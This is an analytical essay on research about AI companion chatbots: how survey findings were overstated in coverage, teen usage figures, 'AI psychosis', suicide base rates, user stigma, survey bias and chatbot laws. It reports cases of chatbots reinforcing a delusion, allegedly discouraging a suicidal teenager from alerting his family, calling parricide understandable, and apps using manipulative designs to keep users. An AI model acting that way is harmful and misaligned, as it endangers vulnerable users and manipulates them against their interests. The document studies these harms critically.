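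Researchers would also have to define serious deterioration in advance and report how many people experienced it, alongside the average result. If 2 per cent of people would deteriorate seriously anyway and a companion chatbot raised this to 4 per cent, a trial would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even a trial of that size could not measure an effect on suicide, which is far too rare.

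Few ethics committees would let researchers give lonely children chatbot companions to see whether the chatbots harm them. But researchers could recruit teenagers who already use one and, with their parents' consent, randomly offer some of them help to cut down. If those teenagers slept more and saw more of their friends than those not offered help, that would be good evidence that heavy use had been harming them. If they only became lonelier, that would suggest the companion had been helping.

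## How findings and cases become public claims

Most people learn about this research from headlines, and a finding can change considerably before it reaches them. The changes are easy to trace for one survey of Character.AI users, because its statistics, the university's announcement and the later coverage are all public.

### From association to "psychological harm"

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Each person answered once. The wellbeing score averaged six answers about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support from others and a sense of belonging. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than those with other main uses, about the same as the gap between single participants and those with a partner.

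Two other results got less attention. People who used Character.AI more intensely tended to have higher wellbeing. People with few friends or relatives to confide in had lower wellbeing, and using chatbots for companionship did not measurably change that link.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an association and not evidence of cause. Just under 12 per cent of participants chose "companionship" from a list as their main use, but that answer also covered using chatbots to "strengthen social interactions with other people", which is nearly the opposite of using them to replace people.

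Zhang and colleagues found a wider wellbeing gap between companionship users and other users among those who used chatbots intensely. The coefficients suggest that the gap widened because the other users' scores rose with intensity. Among people with other main uses, wellbeing rose by about 0.29 points for each unit of intensity. Among companionship users the rise was about 0.3 points smaller, or roughly zero, so intense companionship users reported about the same wellbeing as light ones. The wider gap could therefore be mistaken for evidence that heavy companionship use went with misery. However, companionship users who were readier to share private things did report lower wellbeing.

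The first change came in the university's own announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). "May worsen" is already a causal claim, though a hedged one. The article beneath it drops the hedge and states that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, adds that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reprints the article with a summary, which says that users with few friends "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The word "after" implies that the study measured loneliness before and after chatbot use, but it relied on a single questionnaire.

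The rest of the headline is also poorly supported. Loneliness was one of the six answers in the score. The survey did not find that companionship use went with a bigger drop in wellbeing among isolated people, although the phrase "vulnerable users" implies this. The link between intense use and wellbeing was more positive for people with small social networks than for the well connected.

Journalists then made their own changes. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) kept the causal claim and said the team had analysed conversations from over 1,000 users, though only 237 people had donated any. The headline of El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026) says that chatbots may end up making loneliness worse, but the summary below it correctly mentions only poorer wellbeing. *People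 With AI Friends Feel Worse* used the careful word "correlates", but tied lower wellbeing to "heavy use", which was associated with higher wellbeing overall. Three weeks after the announcement, Gibbs Mura, a law firm looking for clients, published *Stanford Study finds AI Companions may Exacerbate Loneliness in Children and Teens* (2026), although every participant was an adult.

The wording changed most in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* classes the survey as an incident because use of the chatbots "has directly led to psychological harm". Software wrote the entry, and a disclaimer warns against treating it as the OECD's official view, but it still adds to any count of incidents taken from the database.

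So the university presented the association as a cause before any newspaper had covered it. This is common. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers they described, and found that about a third made stronger causal claims than the research supported. Of the news stories based on those releases, 81 per cent also overstated the causal claim, compared with 18 per cent of stories based on releases that had not.

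### When the causal wording has an experiment behind it

A causal claim can be true even if the study cited for it does not establish it. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a French experiment with 12,365 adults. Half had personal conversations with a chatbot over 28 days, while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person.

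Here "made people lonelier" is a fair summary, because the researchers decided who would talk to a chatbot. It is still unclear which part of the task had this effect. The comparison group had no writing task, and dwelling on personal troubles for a month might lower anyone's mood. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suspects that some conversations prolonged rumination. That might also explain why the smaller trials, which compared a companion chatbot with word games or a journal, found no difference in loneliness. The result is still the best evidence so far for the claim that Stanford's announcement made too early. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a trial in which ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants.

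Headline writers can overstate experiments as well. A headline in The Star said that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". The article beneath it describes a trial by Li and colleagues in which loneliness fell slightly among the students who talked to a chatbot. It also covers a year-long study by Folk and Dunn that does point towards more loneliness, but PsyPost quotes the researchers urging "caution" because their analysis was exploratory.

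### The 72 per cent

The claim that 72 per cent of American teenagers have used AI companions comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report on its survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. The questionnaire described companions as "like digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", designed for conversations that feel personal. It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples and noted that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions.

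The 72 per cent includes anyone who had done this once. Other answers from the same survey give a better idea of how many teenagers are attached to a chatbot:

| Answer | Share of all teenagers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Have ever used an AI companion | 72 |
| Use one at least a few times a month | 52 |
| Use one every day | 13 |
| Use or view it as a tool or program | 46 |
| Use it for any social interaction or relationship | 33 |
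| Use it for emotional or mental health support | 12 |
| Use or view it as a friend or best friend | 9 |
| Use it for romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8 |

Even the 33 per cent includes role-play and practising conversations. Teenagers could give several answers, so the last three rows cannot be added together.

Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) opens with 72 per cent of teenagers who "say they use AI for companionship", but the figure, from a Common Sense Media survey, counts anyone who had tried an AI companion even once, for whatever reason. Futurism reported that the survey's definition of AI companions left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, although the questionnaire named ChatGPT. In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the organisation's founder, James Steyer, described a generation that is "replacing human"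 connection. Among users in the survey, however, 80 per cent spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6 per cent spent less.

Public claims also tend to omit which group a percentage refers to. A third of teenage users had discussed something serious with an AI companion instead of a person, which is just under a quarter of all teenagers.

The 72 per cent may be too high. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) makes that confusion more plausible. It found that 71 per cent of those aged 13 to 15, and 77 per cent of those aged 16 and 17, had ever used an AI chatbot. If 72 per cent had used a companion a year earlier, then almost every teenager who had used a chatbot had used one as a companion, which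 is hard to believe. Sampling might explain a little of the high figure. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 341 of the 1,060 interviews in the earlier survey came from a panel that was not a random sample.

In its 2026 report, Common Sense Media is more careful about cause than most of the coverage of adults. About 54 per cent of the children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests both that lonely children turn to AI and that relying on AI crowds out healthier ways of coping.

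### "AI psychosis"

No psychiatric manual lists "AI psychosis", and it is unclear who coined the phrase. The idea can be traced to a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, in which the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. He had no cases, but reasoned that a conversation that feels human, with something the user knows is not human, might feed delusions in such people.

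By the summer of 2025 journalists were writing about "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI psychosis", and Østergaard reported that users and worried relatives had been contacting him. In August, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, posted that he had seen 12 people that year who were hospitalised after losing touch with reality because of AI. That causal claim spread more widely than his more guarded comments in interviews, where he said the patients also had other problems, such as drug use or a mood disorder.

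One of the most detailed case reports comes from Joseph Pierre and three colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She was taking prescribed stimulants and had gone without sleep. The doctors read her chat logs and found that the program had encouraged the belief and assured her she was not crazy. She recovered on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after she had stopped taking it, gone back to the stimulants and continued her long chatbot sessions.

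Any of those three things could have brought on the relapse, and the causes of the first episode are just as hard to separate. The report is good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion as it forms, even in someone without a previous diagnosis. It can't show that she would have stayed well without the chatbot, let alone that chatbots are making psychosis more common. To test whether they are, researchers would need to compare how often new cases occur among heavy users and among similar people who don't use chatbots.

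The word "psychosis" also covers more than most of the stories do. They describe delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking common in schizophrenia. Some psychiatrists prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", which is less catchy but narrower.

A large count of ill users cannot show whether chatbots made them ill unless we know how many would have been ill anyway. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people out of about 800 million. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which would be more than 2.6 million people in a group that size. The two figures measure different things, since most people with schizophrenia do not reveal it to a chatbot in a given week.

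### Deaths and coincidence

The same problem arises with suicide, the most serious outcome. Stackpole's calculation for role-playing games multiplies the number of users by the yearly suicide rate to estimate how many deaths to expect by coincidence.

The age of the users matters a great deal. These are approximate American rates for 2022, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

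| Age | Suicides per 100,000 people in a year | Expected among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 14 | 2 | 20 |
| 15 to 24 | 14 | 140 |
| 25 to 34 | 19 | 190 |

The same calculation can be done for teenagers using Common Sense Media's survey. The CDC counted 1,952 suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021, a rate of 9 per 100,000, which implies about 21.7 million people of that age. If 52 per cent of them used companions regularly, that would be 11.3 million users, and about 1,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if companions had no effect. Counting only the 13 per cent who use one daily still gives about 250 deaths. The survey covered ages 13 to 17, so both figures are slightly too high.

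When campaigners cite the 72 per cent alongside a list of deaths, the high figure makes the list weaker evidence. The more teenagers use companions, the more of those users will die for unrelated reasons.

But this calculation does not show that the companies are blameless. If companions caused 50 extra deaths a year among those 11.3 million teenagers, the total would rise from about 1,000 to 1,050, and a total of that size can vary by 60 in either direction by chance. Nobody is counting the total anyway, because death certificates do not record which apps a person used. Companion users may also be lonelier than others their age. If so, more of them would die even without the app, and comparing them with the general population would overstate the product's harm.

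### What chat logs add

A death rate predicts that some users will die, but not what a program will write to them beforehand.

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in their lawsuit that he wrote of leaving a sign of his plans where his family might find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. If this account is accurate, it would be evidence of a dangerous fault even if he had survived. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The two accounts could both be true of the same logs. Each side in a lawsuit picks the passages that suit it, so readers need the whole record to judge fairly, including how the replies changed over the months.

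Even a full log leaves room for dispute. In the Garcia case people read the same last exchange as encouragement and as role-play.

Harmful replies found in chat logs should be counted as a share of conversations with people in danger, not of all users. OpenAI estimated in the same October 2025 announcement that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If one in 1,000 of them received a reply that made things worse, that would be 1,200 people every week, far more than have appeared in any lawsuit. A tester who tried a few hundred such conversations might well see nothing wrong. Only the companies hold enough logs to measure the real proportion.

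A chat log comes closest to showing that a chatbot caused a death when the person acted on something specific that the chatbot introduced. If someone had planned to tell a parent, dropped the plan after the chatbot argued against it, and gave that argument as the reason, the chatbot's part in that decision would be hard to deny. It would still be uncertain whether the parent could have prevented the death.

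## How stigma affects users and the evidence

Nearly all research on attachment to chatbots depends on users who are willing to talk about it. Many are unwilling because they fear stigma, which is disapproval that marks a person as lesser for something they are or do. Stigma can make users' lives worse. It can also mislead researchers, who may blame the chatbot for the effects of stigma or never hear from the users who feel it most.

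### What users report

For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants, recruited from eight Reddit forums. One posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion but deleted it within two hours because strangers were calling the user psychotic. The same person reported death and rape threats, and knew a woman who had received harassing letters after someone published her personal details. Eom and colleagues chose to treat such accounts as authoritative and did not try to verify them. Twenty interviews can't show how common this abuse is.

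Other participants described condescension. One, a therapist, said their own support group had called them "double-crazy". Another disliked it when people assumed that users "need to be somehow rescued".

Many users avoid these reactions by hiding the relationship. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study, told their adult children they used AI for business. A Replika user told Manoli and colleagues that his family and friends "would think I am crazy". *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) calls this kind of secrecy "closeted intimacy".

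Some users judge themselves just as harshly. A young woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* watched videos mocking people who turn to AI for emotional support. The comments said nobody loved such people, and she began to wonder whether what she was doing was all right. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found similar feelings in Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. One poster felt they had turned against the person they wanted to be.

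Namvarpour and colleagues used software to guess which writers were teenagers. Their largest group of posts, 1,730 of 3,930, concerns the moral, social and academic harms of dependence. This group covers guilt, neglected schoolwork and excessive screen time as well as stigma, so its size does not show how many teenagers felt stigmatised.

The contempt has several sources. One young man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* lies to his friends because they are artists who strongly oppose AI, and they might object just as much if he used AI to write an essay. The person who received the threats blamed discomfort with neurodivergent women who express their sexuality in public. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments, found that some commenters called users delusional or creepy, while others asked why relationships with chatbots should be judged against human ones,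 which are often dishonest.

Not all users meet with contempt. Two participants in *Large Language Lovers* said that people around them fully understood. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a study of romantic relationships with AI, found no evidence of stigma, but its participants were already sharing their romances enthusiastically on social media, which people who feared being judged would be unlikely to do.

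### How other people judge AI users

Users' accounts describe the stigma they experience or expect, but measuring how outsiders judge them requires experiments. Few experiments cover people attached to chatbots, and the most closely related ones are about people who use AI to do something for them.

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, ran six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants in total. Participants gave their impressions of people who had used AI for tasks ranging from writing computer code to composing a marriage proposal. They judged people most harshly for using it for personal tasks. According to the University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, they thought people who used AI for personal messages were less caring, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the writing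 was good and the person admitted using AI.

PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes two experiments about the workplace. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task with either an AI tool or an ordinary one. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone about it. In the second, 1,215 people rated imaginary employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They judged the AI users more harshly, so the fear of being judged was justified, at least in the workplace.

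In *Understanding AI Stigma*, Goh, Yap and Hartanto (2026) developed a 12-item questionnaire to measure stigma towards AI users and tested it on 1,426 people in the United States and Singapore. Scores correlated with fear of technology, anxiety about AI and general anxiety. But the questionnaire covers all AI users, so it can't show whether people look down on someone with an AI boyfriend more than on someone who uses AI for spreadsheets.

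These results may not apply to attachment. A man who has AI write his wedding vows skips an effort his bride expected of him, but Marta, the nurse who chats to her companion Theo on the bus, has not let anybody down. People might judge her more gently for that reason, or more harshly because they find her bond strange.

An inexpensive experiment could settle this. Participants would read about a woman who spends an hour every evening either talking to a companion chatbot, writing to a pen friend or planning her budget with an AI assistant. They would then rate how lonely, competent and mentally well she seemed, and say whether they would want her as a colleague. The descriptions would otherwise be identical, so if participants thought she seemed less well when she talked to the companion chatbot than when she wrote to a pen friend, the chatbot would be the reason. Their ratings of her when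 she planned her budget with AI would show how much of the contempt was dislike of AI in general.

### Harm from shame

Suppose that Marta stops visiting her sister on Sundays because she is tired of lying about Theo, her AI companion. She becomes lonelier, and a survey then counts her as a lonely user. Her loneliness is real and would not have happened without the chatbot, but it also would not have happened if her sister had been more tolerant.

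Whether to count this loneliness as harm from the chatbot depends on who is asking. Marta should count it when she decides whether to keep Theo, because she will feel lonely whatever the cause. A legislator judging whether the app is dangerous should count it separately, because it comes from other people's contempt and no change to the software would remove it.

The evidence that stigma makes users lonelier is thin. Yuan and colleagues suggest that users who face stigma reach out to other people less, which could partly explain the loneliness in Replika users' Reddit posts. But that loneliness had barely risen, and the evidence for stigma is a few remarks from the team's interviews, such as one participant's comment that most people responded negatively when told about chatbots.

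*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an early version of the Character.AI survey that Stanford publicised, reports higher wellbeing among people who used chatbots often and were proud of it. Pride is close to the opposite of shame, so this fits the idea that shame is harmful. However, the finding combines pride with frequent use, and happy people may find it easier to be proud of what they do.

Randomised trials are less affected by this problem, because participants can tell anyone who asks that they are talking to a chatbot for a study. Shame is therefore unlikely to explain the loneliness that the French experiment found among chatbot users. For the same reason, trials will miss most of the harm that shame does in ordinary life.

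Researchers could separate the two kinds of harm by asking users every few months who knows about the companion, how much contempt they expect and how lonely they are. If loneliness rose mainly among people who had begun to hide the relationship, stigma would be a plausible cause. A single survey would not be enough, because lonely people may expect more contempt than they would meet.

### Why users may not seek help

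A user who hides a companion usually has to hide any trouble with it too. The young man with the artist friends told the researchers, "I just cannot stop using it". He has told his friends that he does not use AI, so he can hardly ask them to help him stop.

Eom and colleagues think that secrecy cuts users off from people who could help them look at their experiences critically, and leaves them more reliant on the chatbot and on other users. *The AI Amplifier Effect*, by contrast, argues that support from other users in online communities protects people from stigma and emotional isolation. Both could be true of the same forum, which may comfort a member whose family laughs at her but also make it awkward for her to admit that her relationship with the chatbot is going badly.

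Fear of judgement also leads some people to chatbots. One respondent quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) said it was easier to ask AI questions "without feeling judged". Someone who confides in a chatbot for that reason may then feel they have to hide their chatbot use as well.

Companies can discourage complaints too. One of Eom's participants said that when users went on a companion app's forum to report its disturbing behaviour, the lead developer suggested they must have prompted it themselves. Another received a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested the user had probably tried to get round the app's restrictions.

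Even a safety feature can make users feel accused. A user who had filed a disability complaint against OpenAI described a conversation in which the chatbot's tone suddenly changed and a blue badge appeared. The user "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling". Users who expect this reaction from the chatbot may stop mentioning distress, and the feature would then miss the people it was meant to protect.

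None of these studies counted users who avoided a doctor or kept a bad experience to themselves, so how often any of this happens is unknown. Stigma doesn't silence everyone. Several of Eom's participants spoke openly about depending on a chatbot, and one urged researchers to treat addiction as a harm in its own right.

### Who takes part in studies

Stigma can also distort the evidence by changing who volunteers. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 users to take a survey, and 200 of them have been harmed by their chatbot. If 10 per cent of the harmed users and 30 per cent of the others reply, the researcher hears from 20 harmed users and 240 others. About 8 per cent of respondents have then been harmed, compared with 20 per cent of all the users invited.

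If the rates are reversed, the researcher hears from 60 harmed users and 80 others, so about 43 per cent of respondents report harm. Both results could come from honest answers to the same questions.

The general formula uses p for the true share of users who are harmed, a for the rate at which harmed users respond and b for the rate at which the others respond:

observed share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

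Only the ratio of a to b affects the answer. If harmed users replied at 30 per cent and the others at 90, the sample would be three times as large and the survey would still show 8 per cent. A bigger survey therefore doesn't correct the error. The table shows how far the observed share can stray from the true one:

| True share harmed | Observed if harmed users are a third as likely to respond | Observed if they are three times as likely to respond |
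|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 8 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 18 per cent | 67 per cent |

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the share among all users from a sample. About a third of the 30 people whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed reported negative consequences, including shame. If people with bad experiences were three times as likely to volunteer as other users, the true share would be about 14 per cent. If they were a third as likely, it would be 60 per cent. This range is too wide for the interview figure to serve as an estimate for all users, and Manoli and colleagues did not offer it as one.

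Stigma could lead studies to understate or overstate harm. Harmed users may stay silent because they dread hearing "I told you so", while contented users may see no reason to risk exposure. Where researchers recruit also matters. Yuan and colleagues think people who post about companions on Reddit are probably less stigmatised than other users.

People who do take part may still hold things back. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion, acknowledges that stigma may have affected who came forward and what they shared. In the example where the survey showed 43 per cent, the observed share would fall to 29 per cent if a third of the 60 harmed respondents denied any harm.

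Shimabukuro (2026) suggests that users under-report companionship. Few people in the Character.AI survey named companionship as their main use, yet more than 80 per cent of the donated conversations involved seeking emotional or social support. Shame might explain part of the gap, but most participants donated no conversations, and those who did may not resemble the rest. Someone can also answer the survey accurately by naming entertainment as their main use and still sometimes ask the app for comfort.

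Researchers can reduce these errors by recruiting outside the forums. For Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), YouGov surveyed 4,268 American adults who use the internet to find those who use companions. Such a survey can reach people who would never join a forum, although they can still deny having a companion. Researchers can also compare people who reply immediately with those who need several reminders. If those who needed reminders report more harm, people who never reply may have suffered even more.

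### Warning, contempt and criticism of the product

Some disapproval is a reasonable warning. Zhang, one of the Stanford researchers, told Stanford HAI that people need to understand the "potential downside" of companions so that they will be more careful. Friends may also notice a problem before the user does. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* stopped joining calls with her friends and spent her nights texting her companion until she fell asleep. A friend who complained would have been right, and if everyone had kept quiet for fear of stigmatising her, she might have heard only the companion's approving replies.

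But shaming users may be a poor way to warn them. The young man with the artist friends gave up his companion because he was ashamed, then went back because he was lonely. Another participant turned to a chatbot after a breakup and deleted it about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends and no longer needed the distraction. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that company helps people leave a chatbot more than embarrassment does.

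A company whose app begs users to stay could also use talk of stigma to dismiss any complaint about this as an insult to lonely people. But contempt for users can protect the company too, as Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions* argues. If people blame the problem on pathetic users, they have little reason to ask who designed the app to beg or who profits from it.

Critics can avoid both problems by being clear about whether they are judging people, conduct or design. "People who love chatbots are sick" is a judgement about people, including users the speaker has never met. "You have missed three of your daughter's matches" is about conduct, and the user can check whether it is true. "The app begs people not to leave" is about design, and a tester can check it without knowing anything about the users.

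*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) criticises the design of companion apps. Its researchers went through the screens of five popular apps and found many "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices against their own interests. These patterns would exist even if every user were happy and well. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* likewise recommends that developers let users end a relationship without emotional manipulation, and does not tell users to stop having such relationships.

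Criticism of a chatbot's design can still sound like contempt for its users, because it often portrays them as victims. Muldoon and Parke write about companies that exploit loneliness, and a user may take this to mean that she is lonely and has been fooled. "We're lonely, not stupid", says Sara Megan Kay, who has a chatbot husband called Jack, in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). Critics could answer her objection by reporting how often an app manipulates people and how many go along with it, without assuming that every user does.

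Many of Eom's participants made the same distinction. They rejected the idea that they were ill, but supported age limits and complained about unwanted sexual or violent content. One spent two or three weeks trying to stop a companion on the app Nomi from bringing up a sexual fetish, asked the company for help without success, and then deleted the companion.

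## Campaigners, companies and the laws

Many of the users Eom and colleagues interviewed had firm views on age limits and unwanted sexual content, but chatbot users have had little part in writing chatbot law. Bereaved parents, child-safety groups and technology companies have done most of the lobbying, and most of the rules concern children.

### Who presses for what

Legislators find it hard to tell a mother who has lost her son that the evidence is mixed. A picture in the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine sitting between two legislators with a photograph of her son Adam at a September 2026 event for the state's new child-safety laws. Parents told similar stories in other states, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026). The parents mostly ask for age checks, safety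 testing and the right to sue.

Their lawyers campaign too. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, criticised Google for opening its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in the same week that the company was in court over chatbot harms. These groups can use lawsuits to force a company to hand over documents and chat logs, which other campaigners cannot do. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the usual claims, all based on existing law, which include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that the growing number of suits may push Congress to act before judges set the standards.

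Common Sense Media is the most prominent child-safety group. It tests apps, commissions surveys and sends staff to testify, so legislators often get their numbers from an organisation that also wants them to pass a particular bill. Civil-liberties groups such as EFF and FIRE have experienced lawyers and object mainly to age checks and limits on speech.

The industry has trade bodies such as the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI. Companies can also afford to follow bills in many states at once, which few parents' groups can do. Users have forums, petitions and hashtags. The Keep4o campaign addressed most of its demands to OpenAI, so legislators had little reason to notice it.

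### The hearing of 16 September 2025

The best-known testimony came at a hearing called "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots", before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired it, and Richard Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. Three parents spoke, along with Torney of Common Sense Media and a psychologist from the American Psychological Association. Nobody spoke for a chatbot company or for adult users.

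One of the parents was a mother from Texas who had sued Character.AI under her initials. In *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), she described a sociable autistic teenager who, within months of downloading the app, had daily panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and cut his arm in front of her. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified.

Her statement and Garcia's mix several kinds of claim, and they do not all carry the same weight:

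| Claim | Basis | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A.F.'s son stopped eating and cut himself | She saw it | He became seriously ill |
| A chatbot told him that killing his parents would be understandable | Messages she found on his phone | The app gave a dangerous reply |
| The chatbot caused his decline | The timing, and what the messages said | A plausible cause, with others still possible |
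| The companies "knew exactly what they were doing" | Garcia's reading of interviews with a founder | The company was in a hurry, but not that it foresaw a death |
| This is happening "in every state" | Talks with other parents and a campaign group's report | Other cases exist, but not how many |

At a trial, the company's lawyers could question these witnesses and call their own. They cannot do so at a Senate hearing, and senators who already want a bill seldom challenge the testimony themselves. Both mothers attached their legal complaints, which lawyers write to persuade. Garcia also attached the company's request to dismiss her case and the judge's order on it, but the request consisted mostly of legal arguments and did not include the company's version of events.

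The testimony is strongest on claims that documents can settle. Garcia told senators that she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because the company called them trade secrets, although her lawyers had seen them. A.F. said that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration, a private alternative to court. She said the terms, which her son supposedly accepted at 15, limited the company's liability to $100, which senators can check in the contract without deciding what made him ill.

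Hawley and Durbin eventually took up that complaint, introducing a bill on 16 November 2026 to stop companies from using such clauses when a minor has been harmed online. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the occasion was a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox. Myriam Gilles, a law professor, told the hearing that a right to sue which ends in secret arbitration is "a right in name only". Although the hearing was about Roblox, the bill as described seems to cover a case like A.F.'s.

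Garcia also said that Character.AI's users spend an average of more than two hours a day with its characters, a figure she took from press reports. If that figure is even roughly right, they use chatbots far more than the people in the trials, who typically talked to them for a few minutes a day. Senators could therefore reasonably doubt whether the trials' reassuring averages apply to a boy like hers, though her testimony doesn't show what effect two hours a day would have.

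### Google and the state bills

Companies do much of their work on legislation after media attention has faded. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills that appeared in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in early 2026. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that helped the companies.

Five of the bills exempted chatbots built into another service. Meta and Google, which can add chatbots to products that people already use, might then have escaped duties that a small stand-alone companion app had to meet. The bills also restricted who could take a company to court. The strictest left enforcement to the state's attorney general, whose office may lack the staff for it. They also limited when a company had to treat a user as a child. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", so a company that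 merely suspected a user was 13 might have had no extra duties.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Similar wording in six states suggests a common source, but Transformer did not establish who wrote the exemptions. An executive at the Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it went through provisions with lawmakers.

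Legislators need technical advice, and a company can sincerely want children protected while arguing that a particular duty is unworkable. The Chamber of Progress made this kind of argument about Hawaii. A company that must treat likely minors differently has to find out who they are, which means collecting more data about everybody. But this does not justify exempting a chatbot inside a larger service from a duty to respond properly to suicidal users, since the exemption saves companies money while leaving children in the same danger.

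At least five of the six states now have chatbot laws. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, list Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska among 11 states that had passed one by June, and Hawaii has since passed one too. The exemptions may not have survived, since Colorado's legislators were discussing in March whether to remove them.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also asks Congress for evidence-based interaction guidelines, notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on game-like rewards, and a protocol that pauses the conversation and directs the user to help when self-harm comes up. These measures are sensible, and the last could matter a great deal, but they would not stop a company from offering a romantic companion to a fifteen-year-old.

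Other companies acted before any law required them to. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers in the week of the 2025 hearing. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* interpreted the announcement as a possible attempt to prevent federal rules.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley's own response to the hearing was the GUARD Act, which he introduced in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents watched, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The act would ban companies from giving minors AI companions, which his office describes as chatbots that "simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions". Companies would have to check users' ages to enforce the ban. Every chatbot would have to tell all users, including adults, that it is neither human nor a licensed professional.

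The bill also creates criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. The version Hawley introduced set the maximum fine at $100,000 for each offence.

The strongest published case against the bill comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* argues that the ban restricts so much speech that courts are unlikely to uphold it. The more accurate age checks, such as those using identity documents, threaten adults' privacy, and many children get round the weaker ones. Parents could not consent on a child's behalf, so the law would treat a mature sixteen-year-old the same as a thirteen-year-old. Because the amended bill leaves state laws in place,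 companies would still face different rules in different states.

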